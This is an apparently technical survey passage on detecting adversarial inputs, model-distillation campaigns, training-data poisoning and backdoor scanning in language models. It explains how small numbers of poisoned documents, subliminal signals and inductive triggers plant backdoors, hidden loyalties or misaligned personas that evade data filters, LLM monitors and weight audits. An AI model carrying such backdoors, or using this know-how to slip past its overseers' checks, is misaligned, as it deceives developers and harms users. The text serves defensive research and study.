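Ten failed designs do not rule out one that works, but Tramèr (2022) gave a more general reason for doubt in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proved that anyone who has a robust detector can use it to build a classifier robust to changes half as large. This classifier would be far too slow for practical use but would need no extra training data.

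Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier with one additional answer, $\bot$, which means "rejected". Let $d(x,\hat{x})$ be the distance between a photograph $x$ and an altered version $\hat{x}$, such as the largest change to any colour value. A classifier $f$ is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it gives the correct label $y$ to every $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$. A detector $g$ has an easier task. It must label $x$ itself correctly, but it may either reject the altered versions or label them correctly. The *robust risk* of each is the share of photographs on which it fails:

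$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\le\epsilon}\mathbb{1}\{f(\hat{x})\neq y\}\Big]$$

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(g)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\le\epsilon}\mathbb{1}\{g(x)\neq y \ \text{ or } \ g(\hat{x})\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Without the condition on $g(x)$, a detector could get a perfect result by rejecting everything.

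Suppose that $g$ has a robust risk of $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$. Tramèr's classifier $f$ receives an input $\hat{x}$, which may or may not be altered, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run $g$ on $\hat{x}$. If $g$ gives a label, return it.
2. If $g$ rejects $\hat{x}$, search the inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that $g$ accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If $g$ rejects them all, return a random label.

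To see why this works, take a photograph $x$ on which $g$ is robust at distance $\epsilon$, and let an attacker change it by at most $\epsilon/2$. If $g$ gives the altered photograph $\hat{x}$ a label, the label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If $g$ rejects $\hat{x}$, the search is certain to find something, because the original photograph lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and $g$ accepts it. The search might find a different accepted input $x'$ first. But a detour is never shorter than the direct route, which is the triangle inequality, so $x'$ can't be far from the original:

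$$d(x,x')\;\le\; d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

The detector $g$ either rejects or correctly labels every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Since $g$ accepted $x'$, it labeled $x'$ correctly, and the classifier $f$ returns the right answer. So $f$ can fail only on photographs where $g$ fails, and its robust risk at distance $\epsilon/2$ is at most $\beta$.

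The same argument is standard in the theory of error-correcting codes, which protect messages sent over noisy lines. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver gets an invalid message, such as 010, and knows that an error occurred. If at most one digit flipped, the receiver can also correct the error, because 010 must have started as 000, the nearest valid message. In Tramèr's proof, the original photographs correspond to valid messages, the attacker's change corresponds to noise, and $f$ corrects the change by finding a nearby input that $g$ accepts.

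Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any input that lies within $\epsilon/2$ of one the classifier labels differently. Suppose the classifier mislabels a photograph that has been altered by up to $\epsilon$. The midpoint between the altered photograph and the original is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels that midpoint correctly because it is robust at $\epsilon/2$ around the original, so the detector finds two different labels and rejects the altered photograph. The detector also rejects unaltered photographs that the classifier labels correctly but not robustly. Leaving computing time aside, then, the option of rejecting inputs exactly doubles the size of the changes that a system can withstand.

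### Applying the theorem to published detectors

Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether a claim is plausible. When he wrote, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without additional data correctly classified about 79% of photographs under changes of up to 4/255. Researchers would have been very sceptical of a paper reporting 90%. They would probably have been less sceptical of a paper reporting a *detector* with 90% at 8/255, although by the theorem it implies the same breakthrough.

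He examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector, for example, had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% against changes to an image with a Euclidean length of at most 2.9. By the theorem, a slow classifier could then reach 75% against changes of up to 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another detector had good reported results on MNIST for changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Changes that large can often turn one digit into another, so the detector would have nothing abnormal to find.

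Tramèr thinks the claims made for these detectors were more likely wrong than right, since if they were right, the designers had made a major advance in classification without mentioning it. Most of the designers had tested only a fixed set of attacks, which reveals little about worst-case error, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors. Some systems have mathematically proven robustness, so their figures can't be inflated in this way. Their results closely match the theorem, with a proven robust accuracy of 37% for a detector at 8/255 and 39% for a classifier at 4/255.

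The theorem applies only to attacks limited by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. It doesn't cover stickers on road signs when their size is counted in adjacent pixels, because that measure doesn't obey the inequality. It also doesn't cover prompt injections, which have no natural size limit.

A larger gap is computing time, since Step 2 of the construction requires a search that is infeasible when $g$ is a neural network. A fast and robust detector could exist even if every robust classifier were too slow to use. Tramèr doubts that this explains the 12 results, because robust classifiers seem to be limited by training data rather than computing power. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training photographs, and the errors appear on new ones. He has no proof of this. The theorem also doesn't show that robust detection is impossible,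 since human vision suggests that robust classification is possible.

### False alarms among ten million requests

Even a detector that no attacker could fool would raise false alarms, and these matter more when attacks are rarer than the one in 10,000 of the earlier example. Suppose that a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them hostile, and that its detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%:

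$$100\times 0.95=95 \text{ true alarms} \qquad\qquad 9{,}999{,}900\times 0.01\approx 100{,}000 \text{ false alarms}$$

Fewer than one alarm in a thousand flags a hostile request. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alarm, reviewing a day's alarms takes more than 3,300 hours, or over 400 people working eight-hour shifts. If the operator blocks flagged requests automatically, it refuses about 100,000 harmless requests every day to stop 95 hostile ones.

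The false positive rate matters much more than recall, since even perfect recall would add only five true alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless request in 105,000, or roughly 0.001%. Carlini and Wagner's 1% benchmark is useful for comparing designs, but a detector that met it could still be unusable on a large service.

Operators can run a second, more thorough detector on whatever the first one flags. If the second detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 90 true alarms and 1,000 false ones would remain. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because different detectors often flag the same harmless requests.

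### Copying a model through legitimate-looking queries

In model extraction, each request may be acceptable on its own. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes model extraction as systematic probing through legitimate access. Developers often call it a *distillation attack*. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, a common technique that developers also use to make smaller versions of their own models.

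Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any business customer might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Weak evidence of this kind can add up. If a crude test flags 1% of ordinary requests and 3% of a copier's, one flag is very weak evidence of copying. But over 1,000 requests, an ordinary account would collect about 10 flags, give or take 3, while the copier's account would collect about 30. The arithmetic is the same as in the thousand-input classifier, except that here it favours the defender. This calculation assumes that the flags on one account are independent, but real customers repeat themselves,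 so some honest accounts will also collect many flags.

The copier can respond by spreading requests across many accounts. If 250 accounts send four requests each, each account averages 0.12 flags, compared with 0.04 for an ordinary account that sends four, and no threshold usefully separates the two. The operator has to find out which accounts belong together and then add up the evidence for the whole group. The text of the requests may not be enough to identify the group, so operators also compare payment methods, timing and network addresses. Similar information can help link the accounts to a particular company.

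### What developers have reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying abilities from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The signs of DeepSeek's campaign were synchronised traffic, identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

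Resellers make the grouping harder. According to Anthropic, one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests from other customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, described two further signs to CNBC: accounts that send thousands of requests where a normal user sends a few dozen, and large numbers of new accounts appearing at the same time.

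In the same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models. The wide variety of tasks in the prompts suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems detected the campaign in real time. Google had seen frequent extraction attempts by private companies and researchers around the world, but no direct attacks on its models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks.

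In a July 2026 case, each account showed much weaker signals. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts to extract its models' protected reasoning, the intermediate text a model writes while working on a task, which users normally don't see. The operators broke no encryption and compromised no database. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that activity began at a low volume on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI had fully stopped the campaign by 28 July but was not sure that a single actor was behind all of it.

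In September, Anthropic also accused Moonshot of forwarding its own customers' questions to Claude and training on the answers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. The article reports more than 23 million exchanges between May and July, including nearly 300,000 forwarded requests in one ten-day period. Such questions come from real people, so a detector that reads only the text of a request would find very little.

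Dividing the requests by the accounts shows how differently the campaigns were spread:

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported in February (Anthropic) | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Forwarded questions, ten days (Tom's Hardware) | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |
| Protected reasoning, July peak (Tom's Hardware) | 16,000 | over 4,000 | about 4 |

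The table doesn't establish a trend because the periods and services differ. But 56 requests in ten days is fewer than six a day, which is normal for a customer, and nobody could identify a campaign by volume from an account that sends four requests.

All of these reports come from companies that compete with the firms they accuse. Tom's Hardware notes that Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model was a product of distillation, and Adevărul reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond to CNBC's questions. Anthropic's February post gives no error rates for its methods of linking accounts, so readers can't tell how often those methods group innocent customers with a campaign.

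### How much monitoring can prevent

An imperfect detector is more useful against model copying than against adversarial examples. If it catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who needs only one altered photograph to get through has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. Someone copying a model needs a very large number of its answers, so blocking 95% of their requests leaves them with a twentieth of the data.

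Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods reduced the amount of data that copiers collected by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and claimed a false positive rate below 0.1%. On the service with 10 million daily requests, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 false alarms a day. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September to make repeated attempts expensive. An innocent customer may therefore pay for a request that Anthropic refused.

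KultureGeek also points out that Anthropic measured the reduction itself and only on its own platform, so copiers may have moved to other providers. Any such figure also includes only the copying that the operator recognised, so a missed campaign would be absent from both the "before" and "after" counts.

Tests with adaptive attackers partly avoid that problem, because the tester knows which requests are hostile. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes the company's own automated tests of attempts to recover protected reasoning from an earlier request. The average success rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Even if the reasoning stays hidden, a copier can still train on the final answers, which the service has to give to its customers.

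OpenAI investigates whole campaigns as well as individual requests. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the company takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and shares signs of copying with other developers. Sharing these signs could help detect copiers who split their requests among several companies, since each company sees only part of the campaign.

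Some copying involves no suspicious requests. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company SenseTime of training on Claude transcripts from data vendors, according to The Free Press Journal. The operator may have a complete record of those conversations, but they were ordinary use at the time, and the sale happened elsewhere. Klein told CNBC that copying is very hard to stop completely, though he thinks slowing it is worthwhile.

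## Finding poisoned examples in training data

A developer who screens training data has more time than an operator who screens live requests, and can delete a harmless document by mistake without turning away a customer. But in *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, a language model learns from far more documents than people could read. Most of them come from the public web, where attackers can publish too. The difficulty of finding poisoned documents depends first on how many an attacker needs.

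### 250 poisoned documents

Earlier research on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, for example 0.1%. Because developers train larger models on more text, the attacker would then need more documents to poison a larger model, which would make large models relatively safe. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch.

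The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions and ran each of the resulting 24 combinations three times.

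The poisoned documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger, a behaviour that is harmless and easy to measure. Souly and colleagues measured it by *perplexity*, a number that rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

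The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack. A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1% of the training tokens, as earlier work assumed, the larger model would have needed about 155,000 poisoned documents. The result fits the linear classifier with an extra input for the trigger, in which examples without the trigger have no direct effect on the trigger's weight. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

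The same pattern appeared when the researchers resumed training an existing model, Pythia, and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poison between 0.1% and 5%, and success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. The pattern also held in *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor. The fine-tuned models behaved normally without the trigger and did about as well as unpoisoned ones on standard tests.

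Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor. It worked almost every time when the poisoning ended, then slowly became less reliable over at least 1,700 more steps. The rate of decline varied with how the researchers had distributed the poison, but they had only three such runs and drew no conclusion about the reason.

These behaviours were simple, and a model with 13 billion weights is small compared with current commercial models. More complicated behaviours may need far more poisoned examples. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned a model to produce one fixed sentence after one fixed phrase, and it did so every time after fewer than 900 examples. They also trained a model of the same size to favour a particular politician, but only with users who held certain extreme views. After about 60,000 training conversations, the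 model did this in about 70% of the test conversations designed to activate the behaviour.

Souly and colleagues' 2025 experiments did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reported that backdoors planted in pretraining data could survive it. The 2025 experiments also make the attack look easier than it is, because the 250 documents went straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker's web pages first have to get through crawling, text extraction and quality filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) presents a method for measuring whether injected content gets through these steps.

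### What statistical filters assume about the poison

The simplest filter compares how often each word occurs in the new data and in a reference collection, then flags documents containing words that have become much more common. This works if the poison repeats a word that is rare elsewhere. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested such a filter on a published backdoor dataset whose trigger was the invented word "BadMagick". The filter caught every poisoned example, with a false positive rate that rounded to zero. But a trigger can also be an ordinary phrase or a topic, with no unusual word to detect. In a web-scale collection, many innocent strings, such as usernames and product codes, also occur a few hundred times.

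A second kind of filter measures each document's perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts its text, and removes documents with very high scores. It would probably have caught the poison in Souly and colleagues' main experiment, which contained long runs of random tokens. But the filter can fail badly when poison is easy to predict. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a perplexity filter with a false positive rate of 5% caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in two others, because the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text.

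Other filters examine how a trained network represents each example. Suppose an attacker has added pictures of dogs with a small yellow square and labelled them "cat". A network trained on these data labels a picture "cat" if it detects either a cat's shape or the yellow square. The pictures labelled "cat" may therefore form two clusters in the network's activations, and the developer can inspect or delete the smaller one. This method assumes that the poisoned pictures form a separate cluster that is large enough to detect. Clean data can also form clusters, for instance if some cats are indoors and others outdoors.

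*Spectral signatures*, which *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes among the defences against poisoning, rely on an unusual direction in the activations instead of a separate cluster. Let $h_i$ be the activations for example $i$, $\bar{h}$ their average over all examples, and $v$ the direction in which the activations vary most. Each example gets the score

$$s_i=\big(v\cdot(h_i-\bar{h})\big)^2$$

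and the filter removes the examples with the highest scores. For this to work, the poison has to shift the activations so strongly that $v$ points roughly along the shift.

A rough calculation shows how much this depends on the share of poison. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the examples is poisoned, and the poison shifts their activations by a distance $\Delta$ in one direction, it adds $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance in that direction. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of clean examples in the direction where they vary most. The two are equal when

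$$\Delta=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}}$$

If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the shift has to be about 4.6 times the ordinary spread $\sigma$. If 250 documents among 155 million are poisoned, it has to be nearly 790 times $\sigma$, which is hardly plausible. The filter is more likely to work on a small batch from a single source, where the poison may be a larger share of the data.

All these filters rely on poison being abnormal, but a planted pattern can look exactly like a natural one. Suppose a few hundred photographs labelled "dog" contain a tennis ball. Someone may have added them so that a model will label any photograph containing a tennis ball "dog", or people may like to photograph dogs with tennis balls. The photographs and labels could be the same in both cases. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that backdoors are indistinguishable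 from naturally occurring features without some assumption about the structure of the data. The paper assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data and derives a detection method with theoretical guarantees from that assumption. The guarantees don't hold if the planted feature is weaker than a natural one.

### The same filter as an alarm and as a clean-up step

Suppose that a developer has a filter with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The training set is the size of the one for the model with 13 billion weights. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, its 260 billion tokens make up about 155 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned:

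$$250\times 0.99\approx 247 \text{ poisoned documents flagged} \qquad 155{,}000{,}000\times 0.001=155{,}000 \text{ clean documents flagged}$$

The filter is useless as an alarm because only about one in 630 flagged documents is poisoned. Poisoned documents are so rare that most flags are false, as with alarms about rare hostile requests. The total number of flags doesn't help either, because on a clean dataset of this size it would vary by about 390 by chance, and the poison adds only 247.

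But the developer can delete everything the filter flags. This removes 0.1% of the text and leaves two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An attacker who expected the filter would need 25,000 documents in the training set for 250 to get through. A filter that caught only 60% of the poisoned documents would still cut the original 250 to 100. The developer could even accept losing 1% of clean documents to false positives.

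A filter for unusual text will remove a disproportionate amount of text in rare languages and specialist notation. Still, false positives matter much less when filtering training data than when monitoring requests, and recall matters much more.

Recall is also the hardest figure for a developer to know. The 99% in the example has to come from a test on known poison, taken from published attacks or invented by the developer's own staff, and it may not hold for other kinds. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test in which three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge screened 5,040 harmless examples and 100 poisoned ones. Most configurations found no poison. The hard part of filtering is therefore catching kinds of poison that nobody has described yet.

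### Subliminal learning

A filter that checks documents one at a time works only if at least some of them look suspicious. In *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025, a model acquires a trait from data with no visible connection to it.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the usual experiment on subliminal learning. Researchers instruct one language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They check that the answers are in the right format and train a second model, the student, on them. The student's training data doesn't include the instruction. When the researchers later ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the same one. The effect is strongest when the two models start with the same weights.

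According to *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), teacher models have also passed on traits through code and written reasoning. The paper reports the same effect in models that process images. Hu and colleagues note that misaligned behaviour can spread this way, as well as harmless traits such as a preference for an animal.

The numbers do carry information about the animal. An instruction to love owls slightly changes the probability of everything the teacher might write, including digits. Let $s^\star$ be that instruction, and let $p(\cdot\mid x,s)$ be the probabilities that the original model assigns to possible answers to a request $x$ under some instruction $s$. A developer could try out different instructions and measure the model's average loss on the teacher's answers. Hu and colleagues show that this loss has two parts:

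$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^\star)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^\star)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)\Big]$$

The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the teacher's answers are and is the same whichever instruction the developer tries. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the probabilities under $s$ differ from those under $s^\star$. It is zero for the true instruction and, under mild conditions, positive for every other one. With unlimited data, the developer could therefore uniquely identify the instruction from the data, even though a reader sees only numbers. In practice, datasets are finite and researchers usually remove some of the answers, so this holds only approximately.

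Hu and colleagues then tried to recover the instruction from 10,000 number sequences, with five runs for each of four animals. In one method, the language model GPT-5.4-mini received examples from the data, along with its earlier guesses and their scores, and proposed new instructions over many rounds. It did not name the animal in any of the 20 runs. Its best guess for the cat data began "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver", which reasonably describes how the data look.

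Their own method identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs. It uses gradients to find an artificial input that makes the number sequences more likely, then has the model describe that input in words. The average loss on held-out sequences was 0.516 with the model's default instruction, 0.410 with the true instruction and 0.437 with the instructions this method found.

The method also identified the animal when the researchers mixed in unrelated numbers, as long as the mixture still changed the student's behaviour. It was much less reliable when they had created the preference by altering the teacher's activations directly. It requires white-box access to a suitable model and has not been tested on a dataset of pretraining size.

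A developer who finds the hidden signal still can't be sure what the trained model will do. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when fine-tuning could change all its weights freely, and 87% of the time when fine-tuning could change them only in a few directions. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly when the data contained 500,000 different examples. A developer who trains a trial model on part of the data and sees nothing unusual may therefore still get the behaviour in the final model.

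Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a single direction that training adds to the student's activations. Feng and colleagues suspect that a simple preference is an easy way for a student to fit the data when training limits how much the student can change. If so, more complicated traits may behave differently, which they say remains an open question.

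### Broad changes from narrow training

People can sometimes read the training examples and still fail to foresee what a model will learn from them. Feng and colleagues mention that a model that learns to write insecure code becomes misaligned on a broad range of other subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues, who discovered this in 2025, found that the effect disappeared when the users in the training examples said they needed the insecure code for a computer security class. A scan of the code alone would have found the same flaws in both datasets.

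A reviewer might reject insecure code, but the examples in a later paper by Betley and colleagues, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), seem harmless. In one experiment, they trained models to answer requests for a bird species with outdated names from the work of the nineteenth-century naturalist John James Audubon. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a follow-up to this experiment, reports that GPT-4.1 took on a broad nineteenth-century persona. The effect was much weaker in one open-weight model and not significant in another, Qwen3-8B.

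The answers about birds fit at least two rules: "use old names for birds" and "answer as if this were the nineteenth century". Both give the right answer on every training example, so the loss does not distinguish between them. The data alone don't decide which rule a model learns, as the different results for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-8B show. It also depends on what the model already knows and on how training changes it. A person who reads the data can therefore list possible rules but can't reliably tell which one a given model will learn.

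Betley and colleagues trained a model on biographical facts that match Adolf Hitler but are each harmless on their own, such as a liking for Wagner. The model adopted a Hitler persona. A reviewer who checks one fact at a time has no reason to remove any of them, because the facts identify Hitler only when taken together.

In an *inductive backdoor*, the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from such examples, and neither has to appear in the data. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the year of the first *Terminator* film, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot. Searching the training data for the trigger or for malevolent goals would have found nothing. Most tests of the finished model would also have missed the backdoor, since few testers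 would think to mention 1984.

Diluting suspicious data with clean data is not a dependable remedy either. *Homeopathic Learning* reports that dilution can strengthen the effect of poisoned fine-tuning data. A developer may have to train a model first and then examine it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that narrow fine-tuning creates strong biases in a model's activations, and that simple tools can use these biases to reveal the subject of the training data. But the developer has already paid for the training by then, and auditing a finished model has its own difficulties.

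### Experiments in which monitoring found the poison

Draganov and colleagues adapted subliminal learning to ordinary questions and answers, and some of their poison survived all 11 data-level defences they tested. But according to Feng and colleagues, later investigations found subtle traces of the hidden preference in these data, which people and language-model judges could often identify by reading the examples.

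Monitoring has done better against poison that is openly harmful. In Lamerton and Roger's training data, the poisoned conversations showed an assistant encouraging extreme acts on behalf of the chosen politician. The researchers mixed them with ordinary conversations, drew 100 at random from each mixture, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each conversation for concern on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Share of poison in the mixture | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
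|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger point out that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, so this counts as a success in all three cases. The monitor's usefulness as a filter is much less clear. The samples would have contained about twelve, six and three poisoned conversations on average, which suggests that between a third and a half of them got the top rating, but these counts are too small for a reliable estimate. Two harmless conversations in each sample also got the top rating, a false positive rate of about 2%.

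The data the monitor checked also contained far more poison than Souly and colleagues used in pretraining. A random sample of 100 documents from their largest training set would have about one chance in 6,200 of containing any of the 250 poisoned documents. Checking the whole set would take 155 million runs of the monitor, and a 2% false positive rate would flag about three million clean documents. Lamerton and Roger warn that subliminal methods might evade this kind of monitoring entirely.

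Monitors can sometimes detect poisoned data even when none of the examples is openly harmful. Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on two datasets from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, the facts about Hitler and a set of examples about Israeli dishes. A word-frequency filter tuned to each attack caught all the poisoned examples about Hitler but none of those about Israeli dishes. A language-model judge caught every poisoned example in both datasets, with a false positive rate of at most 0.07%. However, the judge had a full description of each attack, including its target, which a developer facing a new kind of poison would not have.

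## Searching a model's weights for a planted backdoor

A developer who missed the poison in the training data can still examine the trained model, and a company that downloads a model often has nothing else to examine. A backdoor can be hard to find even with white-box access, because a model with 8 billion weights is a file of 8 billion unlabeled numbers, none of them reserved for a planted rule. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates this problem from malicious code hidden in a model file, which ordinary malware scanners can look for.

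Test scores don't help much either. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in hundreds of language models and compared them with models trained on the same data without the poison. Average accuracy on four standard tests differed by no more than about 2.5%. The defender therefore has to find either an input that activates the backdoor or a trace of the backdoor that is visible without such an input.

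### What the main kinds of scanner assume

| Kind of scanner | What it takes in | What it computes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | Weights and a feared output | A string that makes this output likely | The defender knows the output, and the trigger is a short string |
| Anomaly detection | Weights or activations, often from many models | How unusual they are | Backdoors leave a mark that clean models lack |
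| Linear probe | Activations and two contrasting sets of prompts | A score for each input | The prompts capture the hidden behaviour, and some input activates it |
| Version comparison | The suspect model and an earlier version | What changed between them | The earlier version is clean |

Trigger reconstruction treats the search as an optimisation problem. Let $y^\star$ be the feared output, $x$ an ordinary prompt, and $x\oplus t$ the same prompt with a string $t$ added. The scanner looks for

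$$t^\star=\arg\max_{t}\sum_{x}\log p_\theta\big(y^\star \mid x\oplus t\big)$$

and uses gradients to decide which tokens of $t$ to change next. For an image classifier with ten classes, the defender can simply run the search once for each class. A language model has practically unlimited outputs, so the defender must already suspect one.

Some anomaly detectors are classifiers trained on many models labelled clean or backdoored. Others measure activations. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) examined attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. The heads behaved unusually alike when a backdoored model processed a triggered prompt. For one attack, the 99th percentile of their similarity was 0.91 on clean prompts and 0.99 on triggered ones. The difference is clear,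 but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure similarity on triggered prompts.

The same difficulty limits linear probes, which are linear classifiers that take a model's activations as input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Given one such case and one ordinary case, they scored the case that preceded misbehaviour higher more than 99% of the time. Some were built from generic prompt pairs that contained no information about the trigger. These results make probes promising as alarms on a running model, but in a scan before deployment they have nothing to detect unless a test prompt happens to activate the backdoor.

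A probe can also learn the wrong thing. *False Sense of Security* studied probes for malicious requests in general and found that the probes had learned typical instruction patterns and trigger words, which explained why they did poorly on unfamiliar data. Even an accurate probe may reveal little about how the backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tested models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers knew the trigger and found internal features that separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. But these features did not necessarily control the switch, so removing them might have left the backdoor working.

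### ToxScreen: a defender without training data or a clean model

Hughes and colleagues studied what a defender can still do with few of these advantages. ToxScreen contains roughly 800 backdoored models, built from six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The planted behaviours are answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and disparaging one particular person. The triggers include the single token "pls", a phrase about the year, a set of names for Joe Biden, a slangy writing style, and the subject of the conversation.

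The defender has white-box access and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no clean reference model and no information about the trigger. They also don't know whether the model is poisoned. An auditor checking a downloaded model for one specific danger is in roughly the same position.

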